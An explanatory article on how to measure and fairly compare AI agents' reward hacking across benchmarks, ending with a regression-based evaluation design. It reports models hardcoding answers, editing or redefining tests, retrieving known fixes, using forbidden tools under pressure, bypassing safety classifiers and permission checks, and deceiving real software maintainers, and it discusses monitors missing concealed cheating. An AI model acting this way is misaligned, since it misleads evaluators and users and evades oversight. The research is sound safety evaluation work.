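The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating on another suite, AISI's hacking challenges. The older GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), followed by Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and its Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%. With about 475 runs per model, the 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol could easily arise by chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be hard to explain that way.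 AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating, and inferred that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour.

### What system cards compare

Developers report pre-release tests of a new model in a document called a system card. They often compare the model with its predecessors, so a reader has to check whether the tasks also changed.

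Impossible tasks offer one way to keep difficulty from favouring either model, since neither can succeed honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of such tests on Anthropic's models, gives these rates:

| Test | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
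| Impossible computer-use tasks | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer and more capable model cheated less in all four rows. If both models attempted the same problems, neither difficulty nor the supply of shortcuts explains the improvement. But the coding results may rest on few runs. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 runs each, and the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% would then be only three runs. On the computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview's rate fell by more than two-thirds after a warning, while Opus 4.6's rose.

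Results in later cards are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Readers should check that every model was audited with the same scenarios, tools and judge before treating any of these differences as a change in disposition.

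The card's figure from real use can't be compared directly with a benchmark's cheating rate per run. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish users' tasks. These cases, together with very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a long run can contain hundreds of completions. If every run had 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of such an action, about 2% of runs would contain at least one. The figure also depends on the work Anthropic's staff gave the model, which may differ from the work they gave its predecessor.

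*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 has separate sections on reward hacking during training and on impossible tasks. Readers should keep the two separate as well, because developers can give every generation the same impossible tasks but tend to train each new model on new and harder environments. A rise in reward hacking during training may therefore have the same cause as a rise on a capability-matched task set.

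A fall in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that METR and OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR warned that if later models showed much less misconduct, they might have learned to evade detection. Giving Sol and later models the same tasks would not rule this out, so an evaluator would also need to test the monitor on examples of deliberately concealed cheating.

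### A shortcut does not excuse its use

We can still learn something about o3 from its cheating on RE-Bench. The visible scoring code may explain why o3 cheated so much more often there than on HCAST, but it doesn't explain why o3 chose to exploit the code when it could have done the task or reported that it couldn't.

METR tested whether o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted by asking it, after it had produced a plan to cheat, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. This result concerns only one plan, and METR found other tasks on which o3 reliably judged its hacks to be acceptable. A judgement made afterwards also doesn't prove that o3 had the same thought while planning, but METR did find explicit reasoning about reward hacking in samples of o3's private reasoning from other runs.

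METR then tried clearer instructions on a task in which o3 had to speed up the training of a language model. It added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and recorded whether o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

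With twenty runs per prompt, even a fall from 16 cheating runs to 10 would not be statistically significant, so the results can't rule out a moderate effect. But they do weaken the idea that o3 cheated because nobody had told it not to. They also count against frustration as the cause, since o3 had not yet tried and failed when it wrote its first response, though it may still have expected the honest work to be hard. METR acknowledged that the scientific story was contrived enough for o3 to see through, so the 14 runs don't show what o3 would do if it believed that people depended on the result.

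People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. Some had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw. The comparison between people and models is imperfect, but it shows that a visible scoring function doesn't make cheating inevitable.

The same distinction applies to AISI's July 2026 test, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Internet access and disabled safety filters made these actions possible, but agents stayed within scope in the other 112 runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*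 (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, so the other five models took none.

These counts don't show that Mythos 5 was eight and a half times as likely as Sol to misbehave. AISI's researchers traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, and a fair comparison would need the number of runs for each model and how many contained an unsafe action. But creating fake identities and deceiving the maintainers of real software are evidence of what Mythos 5 and Sol will do with such access, even if an older model might have done the same if it had been connected to the internet.

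## What happens when every model gets the same tasks

Giving every model the same tasks, with the same files, permissions and scoring, removes the mismatch between task sets. Models still differ in how many of those tasks they can do honestly and how many of the shortcuts they find.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model cheats only on tasks it can't complete honestly. On tasks that contain a shortcut,

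cheating rate = n × f × u

where n is the share of tasks the model can't do honestly, f is the chance that it finds the shortcut on those tasks, and u is the chance that it uses a shortcut it has found. Of these, u is closest to what an evaluator means by disposition. In an invented example, a weak model can't do 70% of the tasks, finds 20% of the shortcuts and uses 30% of those it finds. A strong model can't do 10% of the tasks, finds 60% of the shortcuts and uses 50%.

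| Tasks given to both models | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 4.2% | 3% |
| Impossible tasks (n = 1) | 6% | 30% |
| Impossible tasks with the shortcut pointed out (n = 1, f = 1) | 30% | 50% |

On ordinary tasks, the strong model appears to cheat slightly less, although it is more willing to cheat. On impossible tasks, it appears to cheat five times as much, which exaggerates the difference in willingness because the strong model also finds more shortcuts. Researchers have used all three designs and disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. Rogero (2026) describes the results as mixed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

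### Contest problems with the tests in the folder

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a template for the solution, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program (hardcoding), by having the program read them from the test file, or by editing the tests. Hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited files flagged suspicious solutions, which people then reviewed.

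In the first experiment, every model got the same problems and files, but each ran in its developer's own coding tool. GPT-5 ran in Codex, Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. The table gives the main results for the 145 problems with clear, consistent tests.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
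| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Claude Code hardcoded answers only three times and Codex only once. Claude Code also had more problems that it didn't solve honestly, 84 compared with 33. As a share of those problems, the hardcoding rates are nearly equal, at 3.6% and 3.0%. This is a rough check, because an agent that hardcodes early may give up on a problem it could have solved honestly.

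The definition of misbehaviour matters more here than the difference in difficulty. Gabor and colleagues class heuristic solutions as misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking. Such a solution might solve small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones. If an evaluator counted heuristic solutions as misbehaviour, Claude Code would have misbehaved on 39% of the problems it didn't solve honestly and Codex on 6%, and unequal difficulty would no longer explain the gap.

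The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers, for example by accepting only one of several correct outputs. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The agents had the same kinds of files and permissions as before, but an honest solution often couldn't pass. A difference as large as Codex's, from 1 in 145 on clear problems to 4 in 9 on these, would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. But the researchers identified two of the nine problems while reviewing runs, perhaps because an agent had hardcoded answers there. Without those two, Codex's rate could be as low as two in seven, still far above its rate on clear problems.

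Gabor and colleagues then ran ten models in one shared harness. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more accurate ones hacked less on both kinds of problem. Across all ten models, hacking showed no significant trend with release date. Better training could explain why Anthropic's more accurate models hacked less, but so could greater skill, since a model that solves more problems has less need to cheat. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out that hacking has moved to harder tasks. Skill is a less likely explanation for the drop in hacking on the nine ambiguous problems, but nine problems are too few to determine the cause.

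### When a gap in test results is not cheating

Stronger models also seem to do better on SpecBench, the set of 30 programming tasks mentioned earlier. For each task, every model got the same specification and visible tests and was scored on the same hidden tests. The harness varied, as did the search strategy, which determines which draft of a program the agent develops further. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between results on visible and hidden tests for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

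But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate ≈ 100% − hidden pass rate

A model that passes 90% of the hidden tests has a gap of about 10 points, and one that passes 50% has a gap of about 50, whether or not either cheated. The smaller gaps of stronger models therefore show little more than that these models write better programs.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately reward hacking in this case.

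Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should have narrowed most gaps if agents had been neglecting whatever the visible tests left out. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on a compiler task rose by 25 points, and the gaps on several other tasks barely changed. The researchers conclude that some of the combinations were hard to program.

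Even the fake compiler, a lookup table of memorised test inputs, resulted partly from the search strategy. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later wrote the lookup table, and the search software selected it because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones. A different selection rule might have kept the genuine compiler.

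### Making every task impossible

Impossible tasks, like those in Anthropic's system cards, are equally hard for every model to pass honestly, because none can. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses such tasks, made from 103 contest problems and 349 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. In the "one-off" version, an AI model changed one expected answer in the tests so that it contradicted the written specification. In the "conflicting" version, the model added a test that contradicted an existing one. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop to report any faulty test.

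Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and the evaluator can detect it without a judge. This is a considerable advantage on complex tasks. When Zhong and colleagues used AI models to monitor for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated most often (76%), followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 (70%), Claude Opus 4.1 (54%), Claude Sonnet 4 (48%) and o3 (39%). Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but note that the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* adds that scale alone is unlikely to explain the cheating, since models from different companies cheat in different ways.

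Ability still affects these rates, because an agent that doesn't edit the tests must also pass all the other tests for its cheating to be counted. Suppose two models would each cheat on the altered test 60% of the time after finishing the rest of the work. If the stronger model can finish the rest in 80% of tasks and the weaker one in 40%, their measured cheating rates will be 48% and 24%.

This may explain why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easier. Their result seems to contradict the experiments with puzzle games and data workflows, where agents cheated more on harder tasks. But an impossible task can't be solved honestly however easy the original was, so extra difficulty can't increase the need to cheat, though it can make cheating more work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why its models, which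 had learned to hack in training, hacked less on hard LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, a set of simpler programming exercises.

Agents that rewrite the tests can avoid much of this work. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models rewrote the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as redefining "equals" so that comparisons always succeeded. Making the tests read-only was therefore especially effective against Opus 4.1, but it left other methods open. Different models can use different shortcuts in the same folder, so an evaluator who closes one may change the ranking.

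Cheating rates also depend on whether agents have an honest way out. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a human. On conflicting tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1, which started at 50%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 looked about equally prone to cheating until they had this option. Instructions had an even larger effect on the conflicting contest problems, where GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one.

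Some of the altered tests may also be faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained to misbehave, excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alterations had broken the test files. If a test file won't run, no code can pass it, even code written to cheat, but an agent that edits the tests may repair the file and pass. Broken files could make models that edit tests look worse than models that cheat in other ways.

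### Pointing out the forbidden option

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) also removed the need to search for a shortcut. In each of 979 simulated scenarios, an agent had a safe tool and a forbidden tool that would achieve the same result. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool returned an error every time, so the agent had no permitted way to finish. Messages then increased the pressure in up to 12 steps, for example with a tighter deadline or a threat to replace the agent. The score was the share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool at any point.

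The scores of the 12 models ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had a correlation of only about 0.10 with ratings from LMArena, where people vote on models' answers. A chart in the paper links higher ratings with more unsafe choices, but the text links them with more safety. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general ability is largely unrelated to unsafe tool choice. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

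Small changes to the scenarios also reversed some rankings. When the forbidden tool had a harmful-sounding name, o4-mini used it in 15.8% of scenarios and o3-mini in 33.2%. When the same tool had a harmless name, o4-mini used it more often than o3-mini (59.3% against 50.8%), although the instructions still warned against it. Pressure also reversed the order of two Google models. Before any pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 36.5%, but under full pressure they chose it in 77.8% and 68.0%, respectively.

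### The same bugs with and without the answers

In the studies so far, most of the cheating happened on tasks that models had little chance of passing honestly. But an audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, found a model cheating on tasks it could probably have done honestly. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor ran models on the same software bugs in two environments. One gave agents access to the internet and the project's version history. The other removed the history and blocked all internet access except to sites for installing software packages. An AI auditor also read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Pro, and judged that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

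Sealing the environment so that the model could no longer look up the fixes lowered its score by 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its original successes were retrieved, it had passed about 55% of all the tasks that way. Assuming that results on the other tasks stayed the same, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the retrieved tasks without looking up the fix. The formula's assumption that a model cheats only when it can't succeed honestly therefore doesn't hold here. Looking up the answer was presumably quicker, even for bugs the model could fix.

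A fall in score is also a poor measure of how often a model looks up answers, because a model's score barely falls when it loses access to fixes it could have written itself. Jain concludes from differences in these falls that reward hacking is far more common in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Cursor sealed the environment, but it could still have looked up fixes often. Jain gives the share of retrieved solutions only for Opus 4.8 (63%). He also doesn't mention any rule against looking up fixes, so that figure is better evidence that the benchmark overstates skill than that the agent knowingly broke a rule.

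The pattern also differs between developers, with OpenAI's GPT models generally losing fewer points than the newer Claude models. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points. On the same SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 with open access (79.2% against 76.3%) but lost to it in the sealed environment (71.6% against 76.1%).

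### Why the studies disagree

| Benchmark | What varied besides the model | Could honest work succeed? | What counted as misbehaviour | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Developers' own tools, then one shared harness | Yes, except on some of the nine ambiguous problems | Hardcoding answers or tampering with tests | Less cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| SpecBench | Harness and search strategy | Yes | Gap between visible and hidden test results | Smaller gaps |
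| ImpossibleBench | Instructions, access to tests, option to stop | No | Any pass | Generally more cheating |
| PropensityBench | Pressure and tool names | No | Any use of the forbidden tool | Almost no relationship |
| Cursor's tests | Access to the internet and version history | Yes | Retrieving a known fix | Larger falls in score for newer Claude models, smaller ones for GPT models |

Much of the disagreement fits the formula. When honest success is possible, skill reduces the need to cheat, as it may have done in EvilGenie. When honest success is impossible, skill can't reduce that need but still helps an agent cheat, as in ImpossibleBench. PropensityBench makes the forbidden action so simple that skill hardly matters, and ability has almost no relationship with whether agents take it. In Cursor's tests, a skilled agent had little need for the known fixes but was probably better at finding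 them. The studies also used different models and instructions, so the formula is only a plausible explanation of their results.

### Whether impossible tasks predict behaviour on hard ones

Impossible tasks would be very useful if models that cheat on them also cheat on hard tasks they could solve. EvilGenie offers some evidence against this link. In its shared harness, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for cheating on clear problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than it did on ambiguous ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so this change in ranking could be due to chance.

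Results also vary between sets of impossible or nearly impossible tasks. Gabor and colleagues compare their ambiguous problems with ImpossibleBench's contest problems, which come from the same source. GPT-5 hardcoded answers on 44% of the ambiguous problems but cheated on around 0% of the impossible ones. Claude Sonnet 4's rates were 33% and around 5%. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to hardcode a correct answer that the tests happen to accept than an answer they can identify as wrong. ImpossibleBench's strict instructions probably also contributed to the difference.

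In *BAITBENCH*, the machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, agents cheated less on the task whose data contained no real pattern to learn, so there was no honest route to a high score. Judges found reward hacking in 16.3% of their decisions on this task, compared with 57.1% across all the tasks. However, the judging was lenient. Agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between models, but judges were told not to count this in itself as reward hacking if the submitted solution did not use the leak.

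Both kinds of task may still involve some of the same processes. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measured a signal inside models that a task was going badly, and found that it built up before they cheated. In a Qwen model, this happened both on impossible tasks and on a separate benchmark with planted shortcuts. The paper compares this to students who become more likely to cheat as an exam goes worse, but who don't all start cheating at the same point. A shared signal like this wouldn't let an evaluator calculate the cheating rate on one kind of task from the rate on the other.

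A model may also have good reasons to behave differently on impossible tasks than on hard but solvable ones. When an agent sees that two tests contradict each other, it has evidence that honest work can't pass and a specific fault to report. On a hard but solvable project, it is unclear whether another hour of work would be enough, and there may be no fault to report. A model trained to flag contradictory tests might therefore do very well on impossible tasks while still faking results on long projects. Impossible tasks could also overstate a model's tendency to cheat. Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a wrong test, which ImpossibleBench counts as cheating, is arguably desirable, and a model that does this might never alter a correct test.

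### What a fixed set can settle

If two models cheat at clearly different rates on the same tasks in the same harness, the difference can't be due to the evaluator choosing different tasks for each model. A fixed task set can therefore show that a new version behaves worse than the old one in a particular environment. It can also show the effect of changing the environment, as in Cursor's comparison of open and sealed access.

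But good results on a fixed set may not carry over to harder work. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from open access. Rogero, citing METR's Frontier Risk Report, notes that the same model tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, where agents rebuild whole programs. The two tests differ in more than difficulty, and Cursor measured a change in scores while METR counted attempts to reward hack. Still, an evaluator who saw only the small change in score would have had little warning of the reward hacking attempts on MirrorCode.

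Adding very hard tasks to the fixed set would help with strong models but reveal little about weak ones. Observing a strong model under pressure can also take many runs with a fixed set. The strong model in the invented example can honestly complete 90% of the ordinary tasks, so an evaluator who wants 50 runs on tasks beyond its ability needs about 500 runs in all. With a set matched at 50% success, honest attempts would fail in about 50 of 100 runs, but the evaluator would have to make sure the harder tasks offered the same shortcuts as the weak model's tasks.

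## Building and analysing a fair comparison

Matching tasks to ability puts a weak model and a strong model under similar pressure, but for a fair comparison the evaluator must also control which shortcuts are available to each. The steps below assume two models but also work for more.

### 1. Match on honest success

Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs but cheats in a sixth of those passing runs. It passes honestly in 50% of all its runs, so the tasks meet a 50% target. An evaluator who saw only the 60% pass rate would replace some tasks with harder ones.

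Counting cheated runs as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have passed some of them honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 probably could have in Cursor's tests. The alternative is to drop the cheated runs. If 10 of 100 runs were cheated and 50 passed honestly, this gives a pass rate of 50 in 90, or about 56%. That figure assumes the model would have done as well on the dropped runs as on the others, which may be wrong because agents often cheat more on harder tasks.

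Suppose 50 of the runs were on easy tasks, with 40 honest passes and 10 failures. The other 50 were on hard tasks, with 10 honest passes, 10 cheated passes and 30 failures. The model passed a quarter of the hard runs in which it didn't cheat. If it would also have passed a quarter of the ten cheated runs honestly, its honest success rate is 52.5%. Dropping the cheated runs gave 56% because it left a smaller share of hard runs in the set. The hack-free win rate in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which leaves out every game with a hack, has the same weakness.

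The size of this error can differ between models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of reasoning on science and mathematics questions, found that weaker models hacked more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly, but that stronger models' hacks were more often marked correct. Counting every correct answer therefore gives a strong model more credit per hack, while dropping hacked runs may remove more of a weak model's failures. The best solution is to match the models on tasks where they can't cheat, which requires a second version of each task.

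### 2. Make an open and a sealed version of each task

The sealed version has no known shortcut, and the open version has one that the evaluator chose. The evaluator matches tasks to agents' ability using success on the sealed version, and compares behaviour on the two versions to see how the shortcut changes it.

Sealing a task may also change it. An agent that loses internet access may be unable to install the software it needs, and one without administrator rights may spend its time on permission errors. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that restricting permissions can make a task hard in uninteresting ways, and recommends giving agents unrestricted access while keeping answers out of their environment. Starting with a well-guarded task and adding a shortcut is usually safer than starting with an open task and removing permissions.

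*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a known shortcut to 89 command-line tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called "admin" in the agent's environment, and file monitors record any access to them. The legitimate way to solve each task doesn't change, so an evaluator could use the original tasks as the sealed versions, which lack this shortcut. The monitors can't detect other shortcuts that the original tasks may contain, so Roth and colleagues treat the hacking rates they measure as lower bounds.

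The evaluator should still check that the honest route is equally hard in both versions. In the first example, the model passed 50% of its runs honestly and another 10% by cheating. If those were open runs, it should pass between 50% and 60% of sealed runs, depending on how many of the cheated tasks it could have done honestly. If it also tried to cheat and failed in another 5% of its runs, the upper limit rises to 65%, because it might have passed those runs if it hadn't spent time on cheating. A sealed success rate of 35% would suggest that sealing removed something the honest route needs. Small samples can hide such a change. With 100 runs of each version and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way.

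A model that obeys a ban on the shortcut allows a more direct check of whether the folder changed the tasks' difficulty. When Roth and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol not to access solution or test files, it opened none of the planted ones in 89 runs. If the difficulty is unchanged, its success rate in those runs should match its rate on the original tasks.

### 3. Use the same kinds of shortcut, and some shared tasks

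Each model's set needs the same mix of shortcuts as well as the same number, because models cheat in different ways. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 36 instances of hacking by six models. In 22 of the 24 instances by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the agent checked which test questions it had failed and wrote training data to cover them. In three of the four instances by OpenAI's GPT models, the agent reran the same method with different random seeds and kept the best score. A set that offered only the first shortcut would miss most of the GPT models' hacking.

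As in the puzzle games, the models' ranking by cheating rate can change with the kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran four models on three benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 read the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests. All four cheated on at least 78% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on no more than 2% of the EvilGenie problems, so neither benchmark separated them much.

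The evaluator can balance the mix of shortcuts by listing a few kinds, such as a readable answer file, editable tests and an intermediate result that nobody checks, and assigning them at random to tasks within each model's set. If one kind fits only long projects, the evaluator should report it separately, because the weak model will never have faced it.

Both models should also run some of the same tasks, so that the comparison doesn't rest entirely on two different sets. The models discussed earlier have 50% horizons of 15 minutes and eight hours, so tasks of about 85 minutes lie halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The weak model would pass about 18% of these tasks and the strong one about 82%, so each would have some successes and some failures.

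The models should also be run in the same harness. *BAITBENCH* first ran each model in its usual coding tool, then reran two of them in a shared one. GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but together they cut the gap between the two models from 20 points to 9.

Planting the same shortcut in every task also makes the effect of difficulty easier to see. Every task in Roth and colleagues' benchmark had the same folder, yet agents hacked more on the tasks that took models longest to solve. Longer runs could give agents more time to find the folder, but this is less likely to explain the whole effect because half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run.

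### 4. Record whether the shortcut was present, noticed and used

Two agents can get the same score on the same task even if only one of them cheated. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which of a telecom company's records belonged together. One agent got full marks by building a program that did this from the files provided. Another got full marks by finding the hidden answers online and converting them into the required format. The researchers' monitoring tool therefore gives one of four verdicts: no problem found, shortcut exposed but not used, shortcut used, or insufficient evidence. When given records from the evaluation software, the tool distinguished exposure from use with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector given only transcripts.

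An agent exposed to a shortcut must notice it before using it, and a strong model may notice one that a weak model misses. In *BAITBENCH*, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the seven agents, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. In the runs that did, it cheated 46.8% of the time. Planting equal numbers of shortcuts doesn't ensure that agents get far enough to encounter them.

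Evaluators can record that an agent noticed a shortcut when, for example, it opens the folder that holds the answer or mentions the shortcut in writing. If an agent doesn't mention the shortcut, that is only weak evidence that it didn't notice it. Both judges agreed that Kimi K2.5 had cheated in 34 runs, and in 47.1% of those runs another judge found no sign that it recognised what it was doing.

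Some logs will not show clearly whether the agent noticed the shortcut. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents inside a simulated company, had a similar problem recording whether agents had read the evidence they needed. Seeing a filename didn't count as reading the file. When the record was unclear, *WorkWorlds* reported results both ways, first counting every unclear case as read and then counting every one as unread. The same method works for shortcuts. Suppose an agent noticed the shortcut in 80 runs and used it in 40 of them, and that in 20 other runs it didn't cheat but the logs don't show whether it noticed the shortcut. It then used the shortcut in between 40% and 50% of the runs in which it noticed it.

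This share is informative, but it doesn't compare models fairly on its own, because an agent that goes looking for answer files will notice more of them. The evaluator can put the models on an equal footing by pointing out the shortcut and forbidding it in some additional runs. When Roth and colleagues told agents not to read the "admin" folder, GPT-5.6 Sol read it in none of 88 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still hacked in 16.3% of its runs. These runs measure whether a model obeys an explicit ban, so they should supplement the ordinary runs, not replace them.

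The evaluator also has to decide what counts as using a shortcut. *Incident-Arena* (2026) distinguishes three tiers: an attempt, which includes probing for solution files; an exploit, which is a strategy meant to pass the checks without making the intended repair; and a successful exploit, which also earns the reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) flags certain searches of the system's files as reward hacking, but treats them as ordinary engineering in a task about a broken build system, where inspecting the system's configuration is part of the job.

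### 5. Fit a model of unsafe actions

The runs now differ in several ways at once, and a logistic regression can estimate the effect of each while holding the others fixed:

log-odds of an unsafe action = β₀ + β₁S + β₂D + β₃O + β₄(S × O) + u

S is 1 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one. O is 1 for an open environment and 0 for a sealed one. D is relative difficulty, measured as the number of doublings from the model's own 50% horizon to the time the task takes a human. It is 0 for a task that the model should pass half the time. The last term, u, is specific to each task. The values below reproduce the rates from the earlier invented example, where the weak model acted unsafely in 1% of sealed environments and 20% of open ones, and the strong model in 0.5% and 10%. The effect of difficulty is a new assumption.

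| Term | What it measures | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | The weak model's log-odds in a sealed environment at D = 0 | −4.60 |
| β₁ | The difference between the models in sealed environments | −0.70 |
| β₂ | The effect of each doubling in relative difficulty | 0.20 |
| β₃ | The effect of a shortcut on the weak model | 3.21 |
| β₄ | How much the shortcut's effect differs for the strong model | −0.11 |
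| u | How far this task raises or lowers the risk for every model | 0 for a typical task |

The interaction term, β₄, lets the effect of a shortcut differ between the two models. In the example it is close to zero, because a shortcut multiplies both models' odds by similar amounts. But the weak model's rate rises by 19 percentage points and the strong model's by only 9.5, so the evaluator should convert the results back into rates before describing them.

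The task effect accounts for cheating being more common on some tasks than others, whichever model attempts them. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a finance benchmark, includes a similar term for each question so that differences in difficulty don't distort its comparison of agent harnesses. Repeated runs on one task aren't independent evidence. If a shortcut works especially well in one task, ten more runs of that task won't show whether the result holds elsewhere. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) deals with this by letting the effect it studies vary by task, and an evaluator could do the same for β₃.

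When D is relative difficulty, β₁ compares the models on tasks that are equally hard for each, such as a 15-minute task for the weak model and an eight-hour task for the strong one. Any given task is five doublings easier for the strong model, relative to its ability, so the difference in log-odds on the same task is −0.70 − 5 × 0.20 = −1.70. The strong model therefore has about half the weak model's odds of acting unsafely when the tasks are equally hard for each, and less than a fifth on the same task. If the evaluator used plain task length for D, the regression would fit the data equally well, but β₁ would be −1.70. Data from two models can't show which definition of D is right, so the evaluator should report both comparisons.

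The regression also fails if the only unsafe action counted is using the planted shortcut, because every sealed run then scores zero and β₀ and β₃ have no finite estimates. The evaluator then has to analyse the open runs alone, or also count actions that are possible in both versions, such as falsely claiming to have finished. With few tasks, there may not be enough data to estimate how much tasks vary. *WorkWorlds* had only eight tasks, so it used a method that estimates the average difference across tasks without estimating that variation. It calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks 10,000 times, but warns that even these intervals may be unreliable with so few tasks.

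### 6. Check for overlap

Before trusting any coefficient, the evaluator should count each model's runs in open and sealed environments at each level of difficulty. If any combination has no runs, that part of the comparison depends on assumptions.

Suppose the weak model has run only in closed environments, where it acts unsafely 1% of the time. Its rate in open environments could be anything from 0% to 100%. On a mix that is half open, its overall rate is therefore

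at least 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0% = 0.5%

at most 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.5%

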